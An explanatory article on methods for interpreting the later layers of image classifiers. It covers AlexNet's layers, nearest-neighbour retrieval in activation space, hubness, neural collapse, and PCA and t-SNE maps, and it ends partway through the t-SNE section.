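# Methods for visualising and interpreting deep layers of image classifiers

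## What do the later layers of an image classifier compute?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "leopard" or "container ship". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer turns one set of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. A training procedure adjusts the multipliers, called weights, over a large collection of labelled pictures until the correct category tends to receive the highest score.

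Each element of a layer is a unit, and the number it outputs for a given picture is its activation. Activations in the early layers still resemble the picture, and printing them as a grid shows a recognisable outline. This resemblance disappears in the later layers, although the final scores depend directly on them. Researchers have developed several ways to interpret the later layers, including retrieving pictures with similar activations, drawing maps of many pictures at once, reconstructing a picture from its activations, and generating pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit.

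Many of these methods go back to AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. Their entry in that year's ImageNet contest, an average over several such networks, left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 the winning error had fallen to 3.57%, according to Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. But AlexNet is small and well documented, and researchers still include it in comparisons, as in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026).

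### From pixels to feature maps

One of the test pictures in the AlexNet paper shows a leopard. Before the network processes it, a program rescales and crops the photograph to a fixed size and subtracts the average brightness of the training pictures. The result is a block of numbers, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The paper gives the input size as 224 × 224 pixels. Later copies of the network use 227 × 227, which gives the first layer a whole-number output size.

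That layer, conv1, has 96 filters. Each filter is an 11 × 11 × 3 block of weights, or 363 numbers. The network places the filter over the top left corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. It then moves the filter four pixels at a time, repeating the calculation until it has covered the picture in 55 rows of 55 positions. This operation, called convolution, produces a 55 × 55 grid of activations called a feature map for each of the 96 filters. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter that responds to a diagonal edge does so wherever the edge is, and the activation's position in the map shows the edge's location in the picture.

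Two simple operations follow. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. Pooling then shrinks the maps: it keeps only the largest activation in each 3 × 3 window, with the windows two steps apart, so that a 55 × 55 map becomes a 27 × 27 one. (AlexNet also has a normalisation step after its first two convolutional layers, which damps an activation when nearby channels are strongly active at the same position.)

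Layers conv2 to conv5 repeat the procedure on feature maps instead of pixels. The table traces the leopard image through the whole network. The last column gives the receptive field, which is the width in pixels of the square that can influence a single activation. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) lists these widths.

| Layer | Shape of the output | Activations | Receptive field |
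|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 290,400 | 11 |
| pool1 | 27 × 27 × 96 | 69,984 | 19 |
| conv2 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 186,624 | 51 |
| pool2 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 67 |
| conv3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 99 |
| conv4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 131 |
| conv5 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 163 |
| pool5 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 | 195 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
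| fc8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | whole image |

A layer whose window is *k* steps wide widens the receptive field by (*k* − 1) times the distance, in original pixels, between neighbouring positions in its input. Neighbouring conv1 positions are 4 pixels apart, so the three-wide pooling window adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels, widening the receptive field from 11 to 19 pixels. After pooling, neighbours are 8 pixels apart, so the five-wide filters of conv2 add 4 × 8 = 32 pixels, making it 51 pixels wide. By conv5, a single activation can depend on a square 163 pixels wide, more than two thirds of the picture's width. For fc6, the calculated width is 355 pixels, which is wider than the picture.

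These figures are upper limits. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) found that activations in layers with large receptive fields still carry information about much smaller areas. When two positions have similar activations, the colours at the centres of their receptive fields tend to match more than the colours further out. Mahendran and Vedaldi observed that the area with a visible effect is sometimes much smaller than the theoretical receptive field. A conv5 activation can therefore depend on most of the leopard, but in practice it may reflect little more than an ear.

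### From a grid to a list

After the last pooling step, the network represents the leopard photograph as 256 feature maps of 6 × 6 activations each, 9,216 numbers in all. Each map is still a coarse spatial grid, so a high number in its top right cell means that the pattern that channel responds to is somewhere towards the top right of the photograph.

The next layer, fc6, is fully connected, so each of its 4,096 units takes input from all 9,216 numbers, with a separate weight for every channel in every cell. Each unit computes one weighted sum, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes the layer as multiplying the 9,216 numbers by a 4,096 × 9,216 matrix of weights. This matrix contains about 37.7 million of the network's roughly 60 million parameters.

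Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that a fully connected layer is a convolutional layer whose filters cover the entire input. Each filter fits at only one position, so it yields a single number instead of a map. The output of fc6 is therefore a list of 4,096 numbers with no rows or columns, and the order of the list is arbitrary. One could shuffle the units, shuffle the weights of the next layer to match, and get exactly the same classifications. Printed as a 64 × 64 square, the list looks like speckle, because neighbouring dots are unrelated. The numbers may well still contain information about position, since a unit can weight the top left cells of its input differently from the bottom right ones, but a viewer can't see that information in the printed square.

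From here the path is short. The layer fc7 mixes the 4,096 numbers into 4,096 new ones, with another 16.8 million weights. It is AlexNet's penultimate layer, the last before the class scores, and its activation vector (the full list of its activations for one picture) is the one that researchers have studied most. Usage varies a little, and Mahendran and Vedaldi apply the word "penultimate" to the class scores themselves. These scores, or logits, are the 1,000 outputs of fc8, one for each category. A last formula, the softmax, converts them to probabilities. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₀₀₀ are the logits, the probability of category *c* is

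*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*_c) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₁₀₀₀)).

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A category whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable. For the leopard, all of the network's most probable labels were kinds of cat.

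Girshick and colleagues tested how much the fully connected layers contribute when AlexNet is used for a different task, finding objects of 20 kinds in photographs. They cut about 2,000 candidate regions out of each picture, ran every region through AlexNet, and trained linear classifiers on the activations of one layer at a time. They scored the results by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the objects and penalises false alarms. With AlexNet's ImageNet weights unchanged, pool5 scored 44.2, fc6 46.2 and fc7 44.7. The two fully connected layers, which have more than 54 million weights between them, added at most two points to features that the network computes with 6% of its parameters. After they trained the network further on the detection pictures, the scores rose to 47.3, 53.1 and 54.2. Girshick and colleagues concluded that the convolutional layers supply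 general-purpose features, and that the fully connected layers mostly combine them in ways suited to the task. The results support this conclusion, though fc7 might well have done better on the ImageNet categories it was originally trained on.

### Why the weights themselves are hard to view

In conv1, looking at the weights shows what the layer computes. Each filter has three numbers for each of its 11 × 11 positions, like a small colour picture, and Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 filters that way. The pictures show stripes at various angles and blobs of colour. In every training run, half the filters became largely colour-blind and the other half colour-specific, because the network was split across two graphics cards that exchanged data only at certain layers. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, explains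 that such pictures are informative because each filter acts as a template. Among patches of equal overall strength, the weighted sum is largest for the patch that matches the weights, so a picture of the weights shows the pattern that produces the strongest response.

The filters of conv2 measure 5 × 5 × 48. Their 48 channels are feature maps from conv1 instead of colours, so a filter cannot be shown as a single colour image. Each filter can be printed as 48 grey squares, or 12,288 squares for the whole layer, but a bright dot in a square means only that the filter gives weight to one conv1 map at that position. To interpret the filter, a viewer would need to know what each map responds to and imagine the weighted sum of all 48, after ReLU and pooling have discarded part of the input. Krishna (2025), in *Lecture 8* of a University of Washington course, shows the weights of a small network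 printed in this way and calls those of the higher layers "not that interesting". Each unit in fc7 has only a list of 4,096 weights, with no spatial layout, on units that are themselves unexplained. Methods for deep layers therefore mostly start from activations, which change with the picture and can be matched against it.

### The corresponding layer in later networks

Few later designs have a layer like fc6. A residual network, or ResNet, consists of many blocks of convolutions. Each block adds a correction to its input, which a shortcut carries past the convolutions. These shortcuts make very deep networks trainable. In Birchfield's toy stack of 30 layers, the training signal that reached the first layer without shortcuts was about 10⁻¹⁹ of the signal at the last, and with shortcuts it arrived at full strength. After the final block, global average pooling averages each feature map over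 all positions, and a single fully connected layer computes the logits from these averages. The vector of averages is the penultimate layer. It has 512 numbers in ResNet-18, 2,048 in ResNet-50 (*Open Horizons*, 2025) and 768 in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows ideas from transformers.

In AlexNet, two successive layers mix all the values in the grid to produce each fc7 value. In a ResNet, each penultimate value is the average of a single feature map, so it discards position but doesn't mix channels. The final feature maps, one step earlier, still contain the positions. A category's logit is a weighted sum of the feature-map averages, which equals the average of the weighted sum of the maps. Weighting and summing the maps before averaging therefore shows how much each cell contributes to the logit. Krishna describes this technique, usually called class activation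 mapping, and notes that it applies only to the last convolutional layer.

Vision transformers cut the picture into squares, commonly of 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each square into a vector by multiplying it by a table of weights. *Temporal Pseudo-RGB Encoding for Label-Free Detection of VEEV Infection* (2026) contrasts this step with the many small filters of a convolutional network. A picture 224 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch vectors. In the layers that follow, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others. Any patch can therefore affect any other from the first of these layers onwards, whereas receptive fields in AlexNet grow gradually. (Swin transformers, a variant, mix only within windows, which brings back some of that gradual growth.) Many vision transformers also carry a class token, a vector that belongs to no patch, and compute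 the logits from its final state. In these models, the class token corresponds to fc7. The final patch vectors correspond more closely to pool5 because they still form a grid, although after so much mixing a patch vector may also describe other patches.

Convolutional networks and transformers are both in common use. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) studied 17 convolutional networks, including ResNets and ConvNeXts, alongside plain and windowed transformers. Neither family performs best on every task. In *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), which classifies events recorded by an optical-fibre sensor, every transformer beat every ResNet at 128 training examples per class, and the same order held from 8 examples upwards. In *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026), which detects changes between aerial or satellite images, a ConvNeXt did substantially better than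 the transformers. According to *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), modern convolutional designs have recovered much of the advantage transformers once had.

Download counts show a similar pattern in practice. In *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a site for sharing open models, Bourdois (2025) found that the most downloaded vision model was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions and which comes in both ResNet and transformer versions. The seventh most downloaded model of any kind was a filter for explicit images, which Hugging Face lists as a vision transformer. These counts are only a rough guide. They measure how often files are retrieved, as Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, and one automated system can fetch the same file many times.

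CLIP is a classifier only in a looser sense, since it has no fixed list of categories. Its image half outputs a vector (512 numbers in the version that *Open Horizons* uses), and users either compare that vector with the vectors of candidate captions or train a small classifier on it. People reuse ordinary classifiers in the same way. Birchfield removed the last layer of a ResNet-18, kept all other weights fixed, and trained a new linear layer to tell cats from trucks with 15 pictures of each. The resulting classifier was right on 98.1% of test pictures, against 63.6% for a small network trained from scratch on the same 30. The ResNet had an advantage, since ImageNet already contains cats and several kinds of vehicle, but the result suggests that the penultimate layer puts pictures of different things far enough apart for a very simple rule to separate them.

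In all these designs, a picture of a leopard becomes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. Researchers can study such a list in three ways. They can compare it with the lists for other pictures, either by retrieving the closest ones or by plotting thousands of them in two dimensions. They can turn it back into pixels by searching for a picture that produces the same numbers. Or they can split it into single units or weighted combinations of units and work out what each responds to. Krizhevsky and colleagues had already tried comparison in the paper that introduced AlexNet.

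## What do nearest neighbours in activation space show?

Nearest-neighbour retrieval takes a query picture and finds the stored pictures whose activation vectors are closest to the query's. People can then judge the retrieved pictures by eye. The method needs no further training and works on any layer.

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer. In AlexNet this is usually fc7.
2. Run a reference set of pictures through the network and store the activation vector of each. For the 1.2 million ImageNet training pictures, fc7 gives almost 5 billion numbers, or about 20 gigabytes.
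3. Choose a distance. The commonest is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract one vector from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
4. Compute the distance from the query's vector to every stored vector, and sort the pictures from nearest to farthest.
5. Look at the pictures at the top of the list.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues printed the six training pictures closest to each of five test pictures, measured by Euclidean distance between fc7 activations. The neighbours of a dog were dogs and those of an elephant were elephants, in a variety of poses.

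The retrieved pictures were generally not close to their queries in pixel distance, which compares the colours at each position. By that measure, an elephant facing left can be far from the same elephant facing right, and close to a grey rock of the right size. fc7 therefore brings together pictures that have little in common pixel by pixel. Five rows of examples are too few to show how often this happens, and the paper gives no score for the retrieval.

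Comparing a query with every stored vector is slow, so Krizhevsky and colleagues suggested compressing the vectors into short binary codes. Babenko, Slesarev and colleagues (2014) found in *Neural Codes for Image Retrieval* that a simpler compression, keeping only the 128 directions in which the vectors of an AlexNet-type network varied most, barely reduced retrieval quality. For very large collections, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, describe approximate searches that skip most of the stored vectors but may miss a true neighbour.

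### How the distance decides the answer

The main alternative to Euclidean distance is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and disregards their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a layer has only two units, the query's activation vector is (4, 2), and the reference set contains two pictures.

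| Stored vector | Euclidean distance from (4, 2) | Cosine similarity with (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1.00 | 0.984 |
| (8, 4) | 4.47 | 1.000 |

Euclidean distance ranks (4, 3) as nearer, because both of its activations are close to the query's. Cosine similarity ranks (8, 4) as nearer, because its activations have the same proportions as the query's, at twice the strength. Both rankings are valid, since Euclidean distance compares the sizes of the activations and cosine similarity compares only their proportions.

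A vector's length also affects the classifier's confidence. Doubling a penultimate-layer vector doubles every logit, ignoring biases. A class whose logit was 2 above a rival's is then 4 above it, and its probability rises from about 7 times the rival's to about 55 times. Two images can therefore have a cosine similarity of 1 even though the network is far more confident about one of them.

Some researchers, including Babenko and colleagues, rescale all vectors to length 1 and then use Euclidean distance. This gives the same ranking as cosine similarity, because the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*). A list of neighbours is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

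### Dimensions that the classifier ignores

Chen and Shah recommend nearest-neighbour methods partly because they consider the neighbours evidence for the prediction. This is true when a program predicts by a vote among the neighbours. AlexNet instead computes its logits using the weights of fc8, and the neighbours come from a comparison that somebody makes afterwards, so their labels can disagree with the prediction.

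One reason is that fc8 discards information. It turns 4,096 activations into 1,000 weighted sums, and 1,000 sums can register changes in at most 1,000 independent directions. That leaves at least 3,096 independent directions in which the activation vector can change without altering any logit. Euclidean distance counts all of them. If *r* is the part of a vector that fc8 reads and *n* is the part it ignores, the squared distance between pictures *a* and *b* splits into two pieces:

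distance² = |*r*_a − *r*_b|² + |*n*_a − *n*_b|².

Only the first piece can affect the classification. If the earlier two-unit layer has a single logit equal to the first activation, the vectors (4, 2) and (4, 9) produce the same logit even though they are 7 apart. The vector (5, 2) is only 1 away from (4, 2) but produces a different logit. In AlexNet, the second piece could likewise determine which pictures rank as nearest.

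The ignored part may still contain useful information. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) examined networks that learn without labels and have an extra linear layer attached during training. The part of the features that this layer ignored still worked well for classifying pictures, and it worked better than the layer's output on every dataset tested except ImageNet. The extra layer is not a classifier's fc8, but the result makes it plausible that neighbours in fc7 share visual properties that don't affect the scores.

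Later networks vary in how many dimensions the last layer ignores. By the same count, the last layer of a ResNet-50, with 2,048 penultimate activations and 1,000 categories, ignores at least 1,048. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that the vision transformer ViT-B/16 has only 768 activations for 1,000 categories, so its last layer need not discard anything. Even then, the layer's weights can amplify some directions and nearly cancel others, whereas the distance used to find neighbours treats all directions alike.

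### Hubs and the reference set

Some pictures, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, measured this hubness because it distorts scores that use nearest neighbours to evaluate image generators. They listed the five nearest neighbours of every picture in a collection and counted how many lists each picture appeared in, so the average count must be five. The table gives their results for ImageNet pictures. VGG16 is a 2014 classifier with fully connected layers like AlexNet's, Inception v3 is a later convolutional classifier, and the two DINO models learned without labels.

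| Network | Activations per picture | Appearances of the top 1% of pictures, relative to the average | Pictures that never appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 12.6 times | 20% |
| Inception v3 | 2,048 | 5.7 times | 20% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4 times | 10% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0 times | 20% |

Without hubness, the 1% of pictures that appear most often in nearest-neighbour lists would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average picture, and fewer than 1% of pictures would never appear. In VGG16, the top 1% appeared in about 63 lists each.

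In an idealised case, hubs are the vectors nearest the centre of the data. Random vectors with hundreds of dimensions, scattered evenly around a centre, are almost at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two of them is roughly the sum of their squared lengths. For a query of length 10, a stored vector of length 10 lies at a squared distance of about 200, and one of length 9 at about 181. The shorter vector is therefore closer to nearly every query. More generally, Salvy and colleagues attribute hubness to uneven density: a point's neighbours tend to lie on its more crowded side, so points in crowded regions appear as neighbours more often.

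Cosine similarity removes the advantage of short vectors but does not correct for uneven density. Across 17 combinations of dataset and network, one of them for music, rescaling all vectors to length 1 reduced the relative frequency of the top 1% from 8.8 to 6.0. A more elaborate correction, which stretches distances in crowded regions until every point's neighbours are about equally far away, reduced it to 1.7. A simpler precaution is to run a few hundred unrelated queries and note which pictures keep coming back. If one of those pictures is returned as a neighbour of a leopard, we can learn little about the leopard from that match.

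The neighbours also depend on the reference set, so adding or removing pictures can change them even though the network stays the same. A search returns the nearest pictures in the set, even if none are close. If the set contains no leopards, a search for a leopard's neighbours may return mostly jaguars, and the row will look as orderly as a row of leopards would. Printing the distances and comparing them with those for other queries helps show how close the neighbours are.

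### Neural collapse

After a network classifies all its training images correctly, further training can still push the probability of each correct class closer to 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the penultimate layer during this phase. They found that the activation vectors of each class gathered around their mean until the spread within a class was negligible compared with the distances between classes, a pattern they named neural collapse.

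The class means also approach equal distances from the average of all pictures, and equal angles to one another when measured from that average. With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(*C* − 1). For ImageNet's 1,000 classes this is about −0.001, which is almost exactly a right angle. The class with the highest logit is then the one whose mean is nearest to the picture's activation.

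If the collapse were complete, retrieval would show little beyond the class label. The nearest neighbours of a leopard image would be other leopards, all at nearly the same point. Every other class would be equally far away, so jaguars would be no closer than container ships.

Papyan and colleagues found that the spread within classes shrank as training went on in every combination of three kinds of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets, including ImageNet. But they measured this spread on training pictures, and they trained without the random shifts and reflections that most people use to add variety. They also used only 600 pictures per ImageNet category, about half of what is available. Their ResNet-152 classified 64% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, barely more than the 62.5% that the much smaller AlexNet had reached on its own test set. They did not test AlexNet,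 which was trained on shifted and mirrored pictures for about 90 passes through its training set. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse takes prolonged training after the network has stopped making errors on the training pictures, though the tendency is visible earlier.

It matters whether the reference set consists of pictures the network trained on, because the activations of held-out pictures vary more within each class, relative to the spread between classes. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) divided the spread within classes by the spread between class means. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, this ratio collapsed on the training pictures but not on the test pictures.

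Even among training pictures, the small spread that remains has structure. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until the vectors collapsed into five clusters. To recover the original ten categories, they reduced the vectors in each cluster to two dimensions with t-SNE, split the result into two groups, and trained a linear classifier on the groups. It reached 93% accuracy on the test pictures, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The sub-clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training pictures.

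This matters for retrieval because a ranking depends only on the order of the distances, not their size. If an airplane and a dog share a label and their activations have nearly collapsed together, the airplane's nearest neighbours can still be airplanes, so the order could be informative even though the distances are tiny. Partial collapse is therefore a reason to distrust the distances between classes more than the order within a class.

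### Similar in what respect?

Nearest neighbours show that images are similar, but not in what respect. If the query is a spaniel on a lawn and all its neighbours are also spaniels on lawns, the match may be due to the breed, the grass or the pose. Comparing neighbours across several layers helps narrow down the reason, as does counting how often neighbours share a separately measured property.

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) searched 100,000 pictures for the nine nearest neighbours of a picture of a sporting dog, using cosine similarity at an early, a middle and a late layer of four networks. In the early layers, the neighbours shared a green background. In the middle layers, they were mostly four-legged mammals, often in the same position as the dog. In the late layers of three networks, they were dogs in varied poses, often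 of the same breed. In the late layer of the fourth, iGPT, which learned by predicting the next pixel, the neighbours had no clear subject in common.

The count used pictures with high, medium or low values of edge density, colour warmth and texture. In the early layers of all four networks, more than 48% of neighbours shared a category with the query, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. The share fell markedly in the late layers of the two networks trained as classifiers, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, while DINOv2 and iGPT stayed sensitive to these properties. The dog's neighbours in the late layers fit this pattern. DINOv2 still returned grassy scenes, while ConvNeXt included dogs on logs and wooden floors.

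Earlier layers preserve kinds of similarity that the last layers represent less strongly, and they work better for some retrieval tasks. Babenko and colleagues tested their AlexNet-type network on holiday photographs by searching for other views of the same scene or object. On a scale from 0 to 1, pool5 scored 0.690, fc6 scored 0.749 and fc7 scored 0.736. The class outputs scored lower than all three. No layer was best for every query. Pool5 retrieved the right matches for one photograph, presumably by texture, and fc7 did better for another. Staszewski, Jaworski and colleagues (2020), in *A new approach to descriptors generation for image retrieval*, added selected convolutional activations from a VGG16 to its fully connected ones. They retrieved pictures that matched the query in subject as well as in background, texture and colour.

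Nearest neighbours depend on the network's training data as much as on the layer. When Babenko and colleagues trained their network further on photographs of 672 landmarks, the fc6 score for finding Oxford buildings rose from 0.435 to 0.545. On a test with household objects, the average number of correct pictures among the top four fell from 3.43 to 3.29. The network had become better at distinguishing buildings but somewhat worse at distinguishing other things.

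*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports a related trade-off between layers. In a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet categories, the layers with stronger collapse were better at flagging pictures from unfamiliar categories (a correlation of 0.77) but worse as a basis for learning to classify those categories (−0.60). Someone looking for odd pictures might therefore start with the penultimate layer, while someone exploring a subject outside the training categories might start with an earlier one.

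### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers often use neighbours to test a network's representation, meaning the activation vectors it assigns to pictures. They freeze the network, classify each test picture by a vote among its nearest labelled pictures, and count how often the vote is right. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) does this with cosine similarity and uses all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures as the reference set. It also reports what share of the 20 nearest neighbours belongs to the test picture's class. That share can be low even when the vote is correct, because the correct class only needs more votes than any other class. If all votes count equally, for example, six leopards would win against four jaguars and ten assorted other animals.

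A vote among an image's nearest neighbours can classify it accurately. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tested this with image encoders from models similar to CLIP, using 1 to 51 neighbours. Voting was generally more accurate than these models' usual method, which compares the image with written category names. It matched EfficientNetV2, a network trained on labelled pictures, but not the strongest classifiers in the comparison.

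A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be present but outweighed by other differences between the activations. Neighbour voting counts every direction, while a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen activations, can learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

Neighbours can also reveal bad labels. If a picture is labelled "ram" but all its neighbours are labelled "bighorn", its label may be wrong. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* traced poor accuracy on ImageNet's bighorn category to confusion between these two labels, since the "ram" category contains both domestic sheep and wild bighorns. Somebody still has to check the pictures, because a hub or an unusual but correctly labelled animal can produce the same disagreement.

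Distance to the neighbours can help catch mistakes that a network makes with high confidence. Shin and Kim first remove the 512 directions in which the penultimate-layer vectors vary most, because distances in the full space mostly duplicate the information in the network's confidence. They then measure the distance from the query picture to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training pictures of the predicted category. A large distance suggests that the picture is atypical of that category.

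Combining this distance with confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 pairings of a network with altered or unusual test pictures. The improvement was largest where confidence alone was a poor predictor of correctness. In one comparison of two versions of ViT-B/16, the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one rose by 0.42 percentage points for the version with the less reliable confidence and by 0.08 points for the other. These gains are small, but the method needs no retraining.

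In species identification, nearest neighbours can help determine the prediction. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that cuts a photograph of vegetation into tiles and finds each tile's 20 nearest neighbours among 1.4 million plant pictures. The system then combines the neighbours' votes, spread over 7,806 species, with the scores of an ordinary classifier. The developers first trained a small add-on for eight passes to bring the activation vectors of pictures of the same species closer together. They wanted neighbours to agree on the species, so they deliberately strengthened the clustering by class, which makes neighbours less informative about what else a network has learned.

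## How are activation vectors turned into a two-dimensional map?

A two-dimensional map shows thousands of pictures at once, whereas nearest-neighbour retrieval handles one query at a time. The map gives each activation vector a point on a plane, with similar vectors close together where possible. The points can appear as coloured dots, thumbnails of the pictures or, in some later work, generated images.

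A plane cannot reproduce all the distances in a space with thousands of dimensions. For example, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but at most three can on a plane (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008, *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*). Every method therefore distorts some distances, and the three in common use, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, differ in which ones they preserve.

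### PCA

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which the activation vectors vary most and plots the vectors along the first two.

1. Average all the vectors to get their centre, *m*.
2. Find the direction *v*₁ along which the vectors have the greatest variance. A direction here is a list of weights, one per unit, with length 1.
3. Find the direction *v*₂ with the greatest variance among those at right angles to *v*₁.
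4. Place the picture with activation vector *x* at the coordinates *v*₁ · (*x* − *m*) and *v*₂ · (*x* − *m*), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

If the variances along successive components are *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on, the map keeps (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂) / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + *λ*₃ + …) of the total variance. For example, if the variances are 6, 3 and 1, the first two components keep 90%.

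For deep activations, the share is usually much lower. Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli*, measured it for a 19-layer VGG network and 806 pictures of objects. *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (2018) reports it for three ImageNet networks after further training on 20 styles of painting, using 1,485 paintings.

| Network | Layer | Variance kept by two components |
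|---|---|---|
| VGG, objects | last convolutional | 9% |
| VGG, objects | first fully connected | 22% |
| VGG, objects | second fully connected | 29% |
| AlexNet, paintings | penultimate | 21.7% |
| VGG, paintings | penultimate | 49.5% |
| ResNet, paintings | penultimate | 17.5% |

The painting networks needed 201, 55 and 491 components respectively to keep 95% of the variance. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), just 14 to 16 components were enough for a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, and discarding the rest changed their accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points. Even for these networks, a map with two components leaves out 12 to 14 of the components needed.

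Neural collapse also limits how much of the variance a two-dimensional PCA map can show. If *C* equally common classes have collapsed completely, their means spread evenly over *C* − 1 directions, so two components keep 2/(*C* − 1) of the variance. That is 22% for ten classes and 0.2% for ImageNet's 1,000. In a PCA map of all the ImageNet classes, most of them would overlap, even though the classifier separates them perfectly.

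The share of variance that components capture is only a rough guide to what a map will show. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) tested how many components simple classifiers needed to reach 90% of their best accuracy on the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In certain layers, components capturing as little as 20% of the variance were enough for accurate classification.

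A PCA map can also show patterns that the training labels don't contain. In the painting study, the labels gave only each painting's style, not its date or which styles were related. The researchers added two smaller layers, of 1,024 and 512 units, to each network and trained it further, after which two principal components of the last layer kept 60% to 74% of the variance. On the AlexNet map, the paintings ran clockwise from the Renaissance through Impressionism to abstract and pop art, and a painting's angle around the centre had a correlation of 0.69 with its date.

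Each axis of a PCA map is a fixed weighted sum of units, so people can inspect it. They can also add a new picture without moving the old ones. But PCA preserves large differences best, and two pictures that differ mainly along the third or a later component can appear at the same point.

### t-SNE

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, concentrates on keeping neighbours together. Van der Maaten and Hinton's method first turns the distances between activation vectors into affinities, which behave like probabilities. The affinity of picture *i* for picture *j* is

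*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ|² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over every picture except *i* itself. The affinity falls off along a bell curve of width σᵢ, so close pictures receive nearly all of it.

The program chooses a separate width for each picture, narrow in crowded regions and wide in sparse ones. It searches for the width that gives the affinities a perplexity set by the user:

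perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*).

Perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. A picture with equal affinity with 30 others and none with the rest has a perplexity of 30. Typical settings lie between 5 and 50.

The two affinities of a pair can differ, so the program combines them into *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n* for *n* pictures. Combining them this way also ensures that a picture far from all the others still has some influence on the result.

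On the map, where picture *i* sits at position *y*ᵢ, the affinities follow a different curve:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ|²)⁻¹,

with the sum taken over all pairs of different pictures. The program then moves the points to make the two sets of affinities agree, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*C* = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ).

Separating true neighbours adds a lot to this sum, because their *p* is large and their *q* becomes small. Putting two unrelated pictures side by side adds much less, because their *p* is close to zero.

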